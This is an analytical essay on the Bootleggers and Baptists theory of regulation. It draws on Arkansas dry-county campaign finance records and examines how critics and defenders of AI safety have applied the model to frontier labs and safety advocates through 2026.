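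Economists often use "coalition" for everyone whose support helps to pass a measure, whether or not they have spoken to each other. Lee describes the alliance as "often implicit and sometimes explicit". Smith and Yandle go on to say that the groups' incentives change after they succeed, and incentives can hold people to a position without any promise between them. In some cases the groups do deal with each other, as in the Arkansas elections on legal alcohol that *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* documents from disclosure reports. Since "coalition" covers both kinds of case, a writer who calls a safety advocate and a frontier lab "coalition partners" ought to say whether they have dealt with each other or merely want the same rule.

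## What campaign records from Arkansas show

In 2014 about half of Arkansas's 75 counties were dry, meaning that stores there could not sell alcohol. When somebody tries to make a dry county wet, the churches object, and so do the liquor stores just across the county line, which sell to its residents. In the model's terms, the churches are the Baptists and the stores are the bootleggers, although the stores are licensed and legal.

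*Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* summarizes the economist Jeremy Horpedahl's research on these campaigns, which he published in full as *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* and also wrote about in a magazine article for the Cato Institute. Arkansas requires campaigners to report their finances, so he could find out more about who paid for what than most people who apply the model.

### Why the fight is over signatures

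A 1935 law allowed alcohol sales in every Arkansas county unless its voters chose otherwise, a right lawyers call "local option". To force a vote, campaigners need signatures from a set share of the county's registered voters. The share began at 35 percent, fell to 15 percent in 1942, and rose to 30 percent in 1985 and 38 percent in 1993. In a case about the alcohol rule, the federal judge Morris Sheppard Arnold noted that most other local questions require 15 percent.

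The sponsor of the 1993 change said frequent alcohol elections were dividing communities. Michael Langley, a former head of the state's alcohol regulator, thought the aim was "to protect dry counties and to protect county-line liquor stores". *A Spirited Revolution* (Harper, 2016), a law review article that favors reform, quotes him but gives no evidence that the stores asked for the change.

Under the 38 percent rule, a successful petition has usually found more supporters than the election requires. Sharp County had 11,496 registered voters in 2008, so a petition needed 4,369 signatures. If half of those voters had turned out, 2,875 votes would have been enough to win. Opponents who wait until the election to campaign have therefore probably lost already. They do better to keep the question off the ballot, usually by challenging signatures in court, which takes money for lawyers.

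Stores near the county line have good reason to supply it. Governing's *Liquor Dealers Leading Arkansas’ Fight to Keep Prohibition* (2014) points out that Walmart, which wanted to sell more alcohol, would lose only a tiny part of its potential business if a county stayed dry, while a store just outside might lose much of its livelihood if the county went wet. In the Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas* (2014), the owner of 67 Liquor in Possum Grape worried about this kind of competition.

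The Arkansas Code's *Financial reports* (2016) requires a committee that raises or spends more than $500 to promote or defeat a local-option question to file a report with the state Ethics Commission. Horpedahl used such reports to trace the money. He then searched news stories, newsletters and the commission's archives for other ways the churches had contributed.

### Sharp County, 2008 and 2012

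In 2006 Marion County became the first county to legalize alcohol sales under the 38 percent rule. A Baptist church organized the opposition a month before the vote, raised less than $2,000 from individuals, and spent most of it on signs and newspaper advertisements.

Two years later, opponents in Sharp County started earlier and had far more money. The Committee to Keep Sharp County Dry raised over $18,000, about $17,000 of it directly from churches in the county. The Committee to Oppose Alcohol in Sharp County raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from liquor and beer distributors across the state line in Missouri. It told the Ethics Commission that its purpose was to "disqualify" the question from the ballot.

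According to the declared figures, the churches paid for their own case. The two committees together spent 94.5 percent of their budgets on legal fees. If they spent roughly what they raised, only about $4,000 went on anything else. Even if the church committee spent all of that $4,000, it must also have spent about $14,000 of its own money on lawyers.

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008) describes what happened next. The group that wanted legal sales submitted 5,017 signatures, and the county clerk accepted 4,620, which was 251 more than the group needed. Two opponents, Yota Shaw and Morris Street, filed separate complaints through different law firms, and the trial judge joined the two cases. He threw out 461 signatures, which left the petition 210 short. He rejected 222 because a canvasser had signed her petition pages before taking them to the notary who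 was supposed to watch her sign. Another 238 were on pages where one person seemed to have signed for somebody else, and the last belonged to a woman whose husband had signed for her. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge on October 16, less than three weeks before the election.

The church group was unhappy that the court had merged its suit with the liquor sellers'. One member told the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* that taking alcohol money "was always out of the question" and that rumors linking the churches to such money were false. Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt him, and the filings are consistent with his account. The merger isn't evidence of a deal either, since judges save time by hearing two complaints about the same petition together.

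Horpedahl adds that the courts recognized the two groups' shared interest in keeping the county dry. The Supreme Court's opinion does not support this, because it deals with signatures and notaries and contains nothing about motives or money. The trial judge may have said something similar.

In 2012 campaigners tried again in Sharp County, and this time no liquor-store committee appeared. The only organized opponent was the Coalition for the Future of Sharp County, which raised about $11,000, all from churches. It spent over three-quarters of the money on advertising and nothing on lawyers. The question reached the ballot and passed.

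The churches' conduct in 2012 is some evidence that they were sincere. They ran and paid for their own campaign when no liquor seller was on their side, which a front for the liquor stores would have been unlikely to do. They also went back to advertising, although lawyers had won for them in 2008, so it seems unlikely that anyone from the liquor trade was advising them.

### Pastors who worked with the stores

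Some clergy did deal openly with liquor sellers. Jacksonville is a dry city inside a wet county. When campaigners tried to make it wet, a local pastor tried and failed to raise money from churches to oppose them, so he allied himself with nearby liquor stores. "[The liquor stores] were honest with me, and I was honest with them", he told a newspaper.

Larry Page, a Southern Baptist pastor, was equally relaxed about such alliances in 2014, when Arkansans voted on whether to legalize liquor sales statewide. He ran the Arkansas Faith and Ethics Council, which traces its origins to the state's Anti-Saloon League of 1899. Reason's *A Modern 'Baptist and Bootleggers' Coalition Fights Arkansas Liquor Initiative*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that his group had joined feminists against pornography and cooperated with Mississippi casinos against gambling in Arkansas. Horpedahl's magazine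 article presents this remark as a direct quotation from Page, but in the Bloomberg story it is the reporter's paraphrase.

These explicit coalitions included sincere Baptists. Given its history, Page's organization plainly did not need liquor stores to persuade it that drink was harmful. Page did choose his argument to suit his audience, telling Bloomberg that people should "locally continue to make the decision" and that he was not asking to make the whole state dry. Horpedahl finds some irony in the appeal to local control, since most of the money that kept counties dry came from outside them. A pastor can believe in local control even if he cares about it mainly because it keeps his county dry.

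The stores were open about their own interest. Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)* quotes a letter from the Arkansas Beverage Retailers Association warning that the measure would be "catastrophic for county line liquor stores". Governing had also reported to a national readership that liquor dealers, rather than clergy, made up the dry pressure groups. A summer poll had the measure ahead by 52 percent to 40, but 57 percent of voters rejected it, according to Time's *Arkansas Keeps ‘Patchwork Prohibition’ on Alcohol* (2014). The stores' side won despite this publicity, so an alliance of this kind does not always need secrecy.

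Some local news reports quoted religious opponents without mentioning the liquor stores' donations. In Craighead County in 2014, liquor stores in two neighboring counties supplied all the money for the registered opposition committees. The television station KAIT interviewed Bobby Hester of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group, who called the signature gatherers "a bunch of greedy carpet baggers". A month later, he was the only person KAIT quoted in another story on the subject. In the Faulkner County newspaper, the president of the local Baptist college, who was also a pastor, spoke for the opposition.

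Although a viewer in Craighead County might well have felt deceived on learning who had paid, the evidence gives no reason to blame Hester. The reporters chose whom to interview, and the donations were in public filings. The committees are easier to criticize, because if anyone disguised their role, it was the bootleggers. One committee, funded entirely by stores in other counties, called itself Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity, which is close to what Smith and Yandle call the covert mode.

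### Twenty-one attempts

Horpedahl counts 21 attempts since 1993 to legalize sales across a whole county. Ten collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and all ten passed. The table lists the campaigns for which he reports the opponents' money.

| Campaign | Opponents' reported money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | Under $2,000, from individuals | Passed |
| Sharp, 2008 | Over $18,000, mostly from churches; over $56,000 from liquor sellers | Kept off the ballot |
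| Sharp, 2012 | About $11,000, from churches | Passed |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900, from liquor stores | Never reached the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000, from liquor stores | Never reached the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500, from a liquor-store group | Passed |
| Johnson, 2016 | Over $300,000, from a liquor-store group | Never reached the ballot |

Petitions also failed in Crawford, Randolph and Yell counties, and twice in Independence County, in 2014 and 2016. Horpedahl writes that almost all the counties with failures in those years had an identifiable liquor-store group. He says that 11 counties have legalized sales since Marion County's vote, two of them in 2020, and that only Saline County did so against a large liquor-store group. Supporters of legal sales there raised over $700,000, mostly from Walmart.

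The magazine's figure of 11 does not quite match the ten in the journal article. If the ten were all before 2020, the two later votes should bring the total to 12. The figures match if the 11 are only the counties that followed Marion, but Horpedahl does not say so. Harper independently lists eight counties from 2006 to 2014, which fits either total. An error of one would not change the pattern.

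The cause of the pattern is less clear. KUAF (2016) reported that the campaigners in Yell County never submitted their signatures. Those in Independence and Randolph fell a few hundred short, and the clerks cited a 2015 state law about petition pages that include a signer from outside the county. The Independence campaigners challenged that law as unconstitutional in the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (2017). According to Governing, supporters in Craighead and Faulkner gave up because they could not find enough signers. The stores' money may have discouraged people in these counties from signing, but the 38 percent signature requirement alone could have defeated the petitions.

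The result in Saline County could also have been different. A judge there ruled that the petition had too few signatures, and the state's Supreme Court reversed him only four days before the election, in Justice Courtney Hudson Goodson's decision in *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (2014). If the judge's ruling had stood, Horpedahl would have had one more failure to pair with a large store-funded group, regardless of how much the stores had spent.

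The stores also choose which petitions to oppose. If they spend money only against petitions that look weak, their spending will correlate with failed petitions even if it has no effect. Sharp County in 2008 is the best case for a real effect, because a lawsuit kept the question off the ballot. But the churches had also brought their own suit, which might have succeeded alone.

### Tacit, or only undeclared?

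Horpedahl concludes that the two groups sometimes work together explicitly but "more often the coalition is a tacit one". He is less clear elsewhere in the article, where he says that coalition members are "not always willing to be so public about their cooperation". That sounds like hidden contact, but the cases he then describes do not establish any.

Disclosure reports can show that a store gave money to a committee, and newspapers that a pastor acknowledged an alliance, but a phone call between the store and the pastor would probably not appear in either source. Horpedahl found many coalitions in which nobody declared any contact, but he could only infer that most of them were tacit.

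The inference seems reasonable. In Sharp County the two sides paid for separate committees and lawyers, which would have been an expensive way to work together in secret. In Newton County neither side formed a committee, and a pastor announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed the petition, which he could do without a liquor store's help. He said this would let people check for forged signatures, though it could also shame the signers. Other pastors admitted their alliances without apparent harm, so the rest had less reason to hide any of their own, although the angry denial in Sharp County shows that some churchgoers would have found such an alliance disgraceful.

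Private belief is harder to establish. Horpedahl can show that churches gave money and that clergy spoke, and it is sensible to take people who do both at their word, but financial reports don't record what donors think. The same is true of AI safety groups' financial accounts.

### How far this tests the model

Horpedahl notes that more than 300 academic articles and books have cited Yandle's 1983 article, and that many authors have used it to explain odd coalitions. But explaining coalitions after the event, even a long list of them, does not test the theory, especially if writers picked the cases because they fit. A systematic test would need a set of proposed rules chosen without regard to whether they were adopted, a way of deciding in advance who counts as a Baptist or a bootlegger, and a comparison between rules that had both kinds of support and rules that had only one.

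The Arkansas study goes further in this direction than the scrubber or spotted owl cases. It covers failed campaigns as well as successful ones, and they are easy to compare because the question at stake hardly changes from county to county. The campaigns suggest that churches without liquor-store money usually lose, as the model predicts.

The campaign records provide much less evidence about whether the stores need the churches. Horpedahl found some religious contribution in almost every case, but he counts an interview or a newsletter as a contribution. Since 39 percent of Arkansans are Baptists, it would be hard to find a county where no clergyman had spoken against alcohol. Nobody can tell what the churches added without comparing these campaigns to some that had store money and no religious opposition. The churches' moral case may also matter less in Arkansas than in Yandle's story,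 because much of the fight is about whether signatures are valid, and a judge can reject a page for bad notarization alone.

Horpedahl says he does not know why the liquor sellers stayed out of Sharp County in 2012, and he leaves the question to future research. Some dry counties have only dry neighbors, so no store owner is close enough to care, but that can't explain Sharp County, where sellers had spent $56,000 four years earlier. He writes that they must no longer have seen it as in their interest to fight. That could be true, but it assumes the model's claim about bootleggers and so can't count as evidence for it.

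## How critics of AI safety turn the model into an accusation

Horpedahl could check the Arkansas coalitions he studied against financial reports. Writers who apply the model to AI have usually had less evidence, and some have gone from identifying who gains from a rule to making claims about what its supporters privately believe.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does this in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published on its website in June 2023. He thinks AI will improve almost everything people do, and he regards the public alarm about it as a moral panic. The people demanding new laws "all present themselves as selfless champions of the public good", he writes. He first asks whether they really are, and uses the model to answer. He then asks whether they are right.

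### From the polygraph to the payroll

Andreessen begins with a fair account of Yandle's model, although he takes his example from national Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists are "true believer social reformers" who feel deeply, "if not rationally", that only new restrictions can prevent a disaster. In the AI debate, they are the people who think AI threatens human existence. He does not doubt their honesty, and says so more plainly than Yandle did in 1983: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and from open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify.

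In the next paragraph Andreessen writes that "a cynic would suggest" that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, namely those whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. He then says in his own voice that anyone who gets a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger".

This changes the meaning of "bootlegger". Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, while a think-tank researcher draws her salary whether or not Congress passes anything. Some advocates may also gain from a rule, but Andreessen doesn't argue that they do. In his phrase about fostering panic, he also assumes that the employer is paying for alarm and not for research, which he would need to show. Still, he has not yet called anyone a liar, because a person who is "also" a bootlegger can be a Baptist too, a mixed role that Smith and Yandle consider normal.

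He then returns to the model and makes his best point, which is that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are genuine – and even when the Baptists are right". This does follow from Yandle's model. A true warning gives a legislator at least as respectable a reason to act as a false one, and the firm that gets its clause into the law profits either way. So an advocate can't answer the worry about bootleggers by proving that AI is dangerous.

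Andreessen overstates the point when he says that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. In Yandle's example, both groups get what they wanted. Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed American banking after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. This fits his account, but it doesn't show that the act made them grow.

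Andreessen next concedes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and he promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He argues that AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own, and that the people who expect it to kill everyone have named no test that could prove them wrong. But he finds their position so unscientific, and so close to a call for violence, that he will "question their motives as well", which he says he normally would not do.

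Andreessen gives three explanations for the Baptists' warnings about AI. He says that some people who build AI confess to its dangers as a way of boasting, and that others belong to an apocalyptic cult. He also says that "some of the Baptists are actually Bootleggers", because there is a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately".

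This last step replaces the model with a charge of insincerity. The model allows a paid advocate to be a believer who "also" benefits, but here she is "actually" a bootlegger posing as a Baptist, and her pay explains what she says. Andreessen might mean only that pay biases people, which is a reasonable worry about any expert. But "paid to be doomers" suggests that these people express a view they don't hold because it is their job.

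Andreessen offers very little evidence for this charge. His earlier passage about pay links to several sources, including a Stanford report on AI, a Brookings Institution article in favor of regulation, a podcast, and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The grant announcement shows that somebody who studies AI risk received money, which nobody disputes. Andreessen quotes no private remark that contradicts a public one and names nobody who changed position when the funding changed. When he repeats the charge more strongly, he adds no evidence.

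Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects to the Stanford link in particular. He writes that the researchers behind it already worked for the university and found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. As far as he can tell, the claim that someone paid them to attack AI is "a plain old lie". Jacobs isn't defending allies, since he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone.

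The cult explanation is also hard to combine with the one about pay, because cult members believe what they say, while someone hired to be a doomer doesn't have to. Andreessen says "some" each time, so he may have different people in mind, but he doesn't say how to tell them apart, so a reader who dislikes an advocate can pick whichever explanation seems more damaging.

A month later he chose a target that fits the model better. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reports a podcast interview in which Andreessen said that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel". He said they want every competitor to need fleets of lawyers and compliance checklists, and want protection from open-source developers as well as startups. These companies are bootleggers in Yandle's sense, and the argument works even if every safety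 advocate is honest. His accusation is also vague, because a spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen had interests of his own, as an investor in startups and a member of Meta's board.

### What "partner with" adds

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, applies the model to AI much more courteously. It says that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that it would be unfair to accuse them of directly seeking to capture regulators. It describes a subtler dynamic in which advocates and companies ask for more regulation for different reasons, and the resulting rules cost small firms more than large ones.

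But in summarizing the theory, the institute writes that industries "partner with" public interest groups, and in its conclusion it writes that companies "partner with public interest AI safety advocates to raise rivals' costs". Taken literally, this describes an explicit coalition, since partners normally know that they are partners. It may even imply that the advocates share the aim of burdening the companies' rivals. That is close to what the institute had said it would be unfair to allege.

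The article gives no example of a lab and a safety group that met, planned together or exchanged money. It argues that public worry about AI makes it politically easier for legislators to vote for rules that the companies like. Those who don't understand the technology have to rely on the companies' experts, who can suggest definitions that shift the burden onto other firms. All of this could happen even if no safety advocate had ever spoken to anyone at a lab, so "partner with" claims more than the argument supports. "Benefit from the campaigns of" would have been enough. The institute probably means the phrase loosely, as economists often do when they say "coalition". It adds that such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns.

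Its case against the companies is mostly about incentives. The institute cites research in which the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and reports that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. A company under that much pressure has a reason to want protection. But this doesn't show that any company has sought regulatory capture, and the article concludes only that doing so "may be a rational strategy".

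Some of the bills it lists also fit the argument badly. One would let the government seize the assets of companies it believes are developing superintelligence, and other proposals would pause data center construction across the country. Large labs have no obvious reason to want either. A critic therefore has to work out who gains from each bill separately.

### One company in both roles

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made one of the most quoted accusations in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

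Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

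Sacks doesn't mention Baptists or bootleggers in either sentence, and a person can allege regulatory capture without Yandle's model. Sacks also claims more than that a rule would favor Anthropic. "Strategy" implies that the company seeks the benefit deliberately, and "fear-mongering" implies that it stirs up fear on purpose. The closest match in the 2014 book is the covert mode, in which the bootlegger makes the moral argument himself. To show that Clark fits this mode, Sacks would need some evidence that Clark was not really afraid, and an essay in which Clark says he is afraid suggests the opposite. Clark could be afraid and also work for a company that would gain.

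Sacks aimed this charge at Anthropic. It does not extend to advocates outside the company unless somebody shows that they are acting for it, as several writers tried to do in 2026.

### The reactions of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for slower AI development under outside evaluation and regulation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace over nine hours that Saturday.

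Some of the opposition was ordinary disagreement about policy. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about competition from China and said the companies had a responsibility to make their own products safe. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown.

Sacks also responded. He had left his White House post in March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies were the frontier. He then told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or that METR, a nonprofit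 that evaluates AI models, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. "Most of all", he wrote, they should stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He argued that safer models also protect a company from lawsuits and are what its customers want.

Much of this is compatible with sincere fear, and a motive that isn't purely altruistic may still be partly altruistic. Sacks admits that he can't see what the labs see, and says he supports them if their unreleased models have scared them into slowing down.

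The post ends with a conditional accusation of bad faith. If the companies slow down without demanding their preferred rules, they will earn goodwill. If they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else "an election-season psyop". Slowing down is expensive, so a lab that did it on these terms would provide good evidence of sincerity. Failing to do so would be much weaker evidence of bad faith, because a lab's leaders might honestly fear the technology and still refuse to slow down alone if they expected a less careful rival to take their place.

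PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) also uses the word "cabal", but its "Biden Cabal" is the previous administration, not the safety movement. The article connects Amodei's proposal with Andreessen's story that Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". Andreessen said that he was partly paraphrasing. If his account is accurate, it is evidence about what some officials wanted, but not about safety advocates.

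### Shared donors and public agreements

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tries to connect AI safety advocates to Anthropic through money. Townhall concludes that "the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated." Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and finance safety work. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving.

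A common source of money is stronger evidence of a connection than a common interest, so this is better evidence than Andreessen offered. But it does not show that a donor told anyone what to say, or that the recipients would have said something else without the grant. An investor who feared AI might well fund both a lab he considered careful and groups that wanted restraint.

Malone News describes the same events as partly coordinated. Its account begins with Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which he announced on September 3, and continues with Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's call for mandatory regulation, and Amodei's essay. Some coordination does seem to have occurred, since Malone News cites press reports that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, coordinated the timing of their public statements.

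Malone News also draws a faulty inference from the bill's timing. It finds it suspicious that the bill came five days before the incident its sponsors use to justify it. Judging by the dates, that incident must be Coxon's resignation, but the same article later reports that the sponsors cited a different incident, at OpenAI in July.

Even so, Malone News says that the pattern "does not require a centrally organized conspiracy". It cites the political scientist John Kingdon, who described how groups with prepared proposals move quickly when public attention shifts. These groups are much like the firm that reads about a moral campaign in the newspaper and sees an opportunity.

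Four consumers have accused AI companies of an agreement in the literal sense. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the class action they filed in California on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate the main American antitrust law. According to the complaint, the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The complaint relies on statements such as one by OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

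These plaintiffs do not allege that the labs' safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because competitors can break antitrust law while sincerely believing that they are preventing a disaster. They accuse the labs of agreeing with one another, not with advocates, so in the model's terms the alleged agreement is among possible bootleggers. A court would still have to decide whether the public statements amount to an agreement.

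The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, from October 2026, does name the model. It allows that Amodei "may indeed have some benevolent intentions" and asks who benefits. One of its answers, which most of the other critics miss, is that if every lab slows down together, each can spend less on training without fear that a rival will overtake it. This is a plausible financial motive that doesn't depend on keeping startups out. The article then says that "unholy alliances often form" between moral supporters of regulation and those who profit, "just as with bootleggers and Baptists", but it doesn't describe any such alliance in detail. The closest it comes is its account of METR's links to Anthropic through donors and family, and those links concern who would carry out the evaluations, not who campaigned for them.

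The broadest charge came after Amodei published a second essay in November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) calls the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates" and claims that any outside auditors would in effect be his people. If that were true, there would be no independent Baptists in AI. But the same article calls Anthropic "the creature of a movement" and says the AI safety movement founded it. A movement that existed before the company can't have begun as the company's front, although it could have become one since. Hot Air supports its claim partly with speculation about who has lived or slept with whom, which has no bearing on whether anyone believes in the danger.

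The table sets out what the main texts allege.

| Source of the charge | Does it name the model? | Does it allege insincerity? | Does it allege an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Yes | Yes, against people paid to work on AI risk | No; a cartel is what the executives hope for |
| R Street Institute | Yes | No | "Partner with" suggests one |
| Sacks, October 2025 | No | "Fear-mongering" implies it | No |
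| Sacks, September 2026 | No | In part, and on a condition | He says the labs want permission to form a cartel |
| Townhall, on shared donors | No | By implication | By implication |
| The consumers' lawsuit | It relies on antitrust law | No | Yes, a public one among four labs |
| The American Conservative | Yes | No | It speaks of a cartel and of "alliances" |

Only three of the seven name the model, and only Andreessen both names it and openly accuses advocates of insincerity. Most of the hostility in 2026 therefore did not come from misreading Yandle. The critics alleged capture or a cartel, and some added insinuations about motive that they could have made without his work.

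### A charge from the safety side

People who worry about AI have also accused Anthropic of putting its own interests first. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (October 2026), the blogger thezvi attacked a bill that the company was reportedly offering to members of Congress. The bill would override important state laws, and its enforcement provisions were weaker than those of the FRONTIER Act, an earlier bill. He writes that Anthropic's policy team seems to have chosen to protect the company's business "at the expense of safety considerations".

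Andreessen and Sacks suspect that labs want strict rules to burden their rivals, while Thezvi suspects that Anthropic wants weak rules to protect itself. Hot Air objects to sample legislation that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated, which would count a model as "frontier" if training it took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, and the California and New York laws set the line at 10²⁶. A 10²⁵ threshold could catch much smaller companies than Amodei says he wants to regulate.

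These complaints don't necessarily conflict, since a broad rule with light enforcement might suit a large company. They are also better evidence of bootlegging than guesses about what Amodei feels, because they are based on a proposal's wording and who would gain from it, which is what Yandle examined in the scrubber rule. The wording may still have an honest explanation. Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, suggests that someone who took safety seriously might leave out emergency shutdown powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

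### Warnings as advertising

A separate claim about motives often appears alongside the model. Its supporters say that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Andreessen makes an early version of this claim in his essay. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's reply to the guilt Robert Oppenheimer expressed over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen asks how else a person could claim such importance for his work without sounding boastful.

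Sacks said something similar about headlines in a May 2025 podcast, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accused Anthropic of a pattern of making "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He agreed that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were legitimate concerns, but he said the company had hyped them beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. By August 2026 he was describing that agenda as regulation. He called the federal oversight that Amodei favored a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

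Yandle's bootlegger gains nothing if the law fails. A company that warns of extinction as advertising benefits as soon as newspapers print the warning, even if Congress never acts, and it might prefer that Congress did nothing. The claim that such warnings are advertising therefore doesn't depend on a moral campaign, a regulator or an injured competitor, which are most of the parts of Yandle's model. It does depend on the warning impressing more customers and investors than it frightens away. That isn't obvious, since Townhall cites a report that Anthropic planned to list a public backlash against AI among the risks of buying its shares.

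The claim also applies to fewer people. A campaigner with no AI model to sell may enjoy attention or need donations, but she earns nothing when the public decides that Anthropic's products are frighteningly capable. Critics who call extinction warnings marketing need another explanation for her warnings.

A warning can be true and sincere even if it also works as advertising. Oppenheimer may have been vain, but the bomb he helped build worked. Whether Sacks is right that Anthropic exaggerates depends on how dangerous AI is, and information about the company's motives would not settle that.

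A post that Hot Air quoted in December combines the two kinds of charge. Amodei had announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which resembles the voluntary restraint that Sacks had asked for in September. The post calls the announcement "PR alchemy" that presented a missed deadline as moral heroism. It adds that Amodei wants a legal speed limit so that his competitors have to wait for Anthropic to catch up. Anthropic's internal schedules could show whether it had simply missed a deadline. To judge the speed-limit complaint, a critic would have to work out which companies the proposed law would slow down.

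## How safety advocates answer, and which answers meet the model

When told that their warnings serve industry, some safety advocates and lab employees defend their sincerity. Some deny that the companies are on their side, and point to rules that the companies lobbied against. A few accept that companies may profit from a rule, and argue about who would gain and whether the rule is worth having anyway. Whether an answer succeeds depends on which accusation it is meant to address, and only some of the accusations come from Yandle's model.

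### "I left Google"

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks of AI. He said they wanted to shut down competition and bring on strict regulation, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, had left Google that May. Business Insider quotes his reply: "A datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory is that I left Google". He said he had left to speak freely about the threat.

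Hinton's departure is good evidence that Google wasn't paying him to spread alarm, since he wouldn't have needed to leave to do that. But Ng had accused the companies, and Hinton's resignation doesn't show what their executives believe.

Ng also wrote in his newsletter that he feared "overhyped risks" would let lobbyists obtain "stifling regulations that suppress open-source" software. This could happen even if everyone who overstated the risks believed in them, so proving Hinton's sincerity would not make Ng's fear less reasonable.

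Advocates can also point out that the worry about AI is older than the AI companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither can have invented the idea to sell its products. A company can still take up an old fear because it is useful, as the corn growers took up global warming in 1998. The age of the idea is therefore a better defense for people who have held it for decades than for an executive who began to mention it recently.

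### Coxon and Hubinger

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that "this is not a marketing stunt."

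Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. That would mean they are more frightened than they admit, whereas a critic alleging insincerity would need to show that they are less frightened than they claim. This is one man's account of his colleagues' conversations, but he heard them himself, and he was criticizing both employers.

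Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. He had been there for four months and would have needed six for any of the shares to become his, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. He told her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

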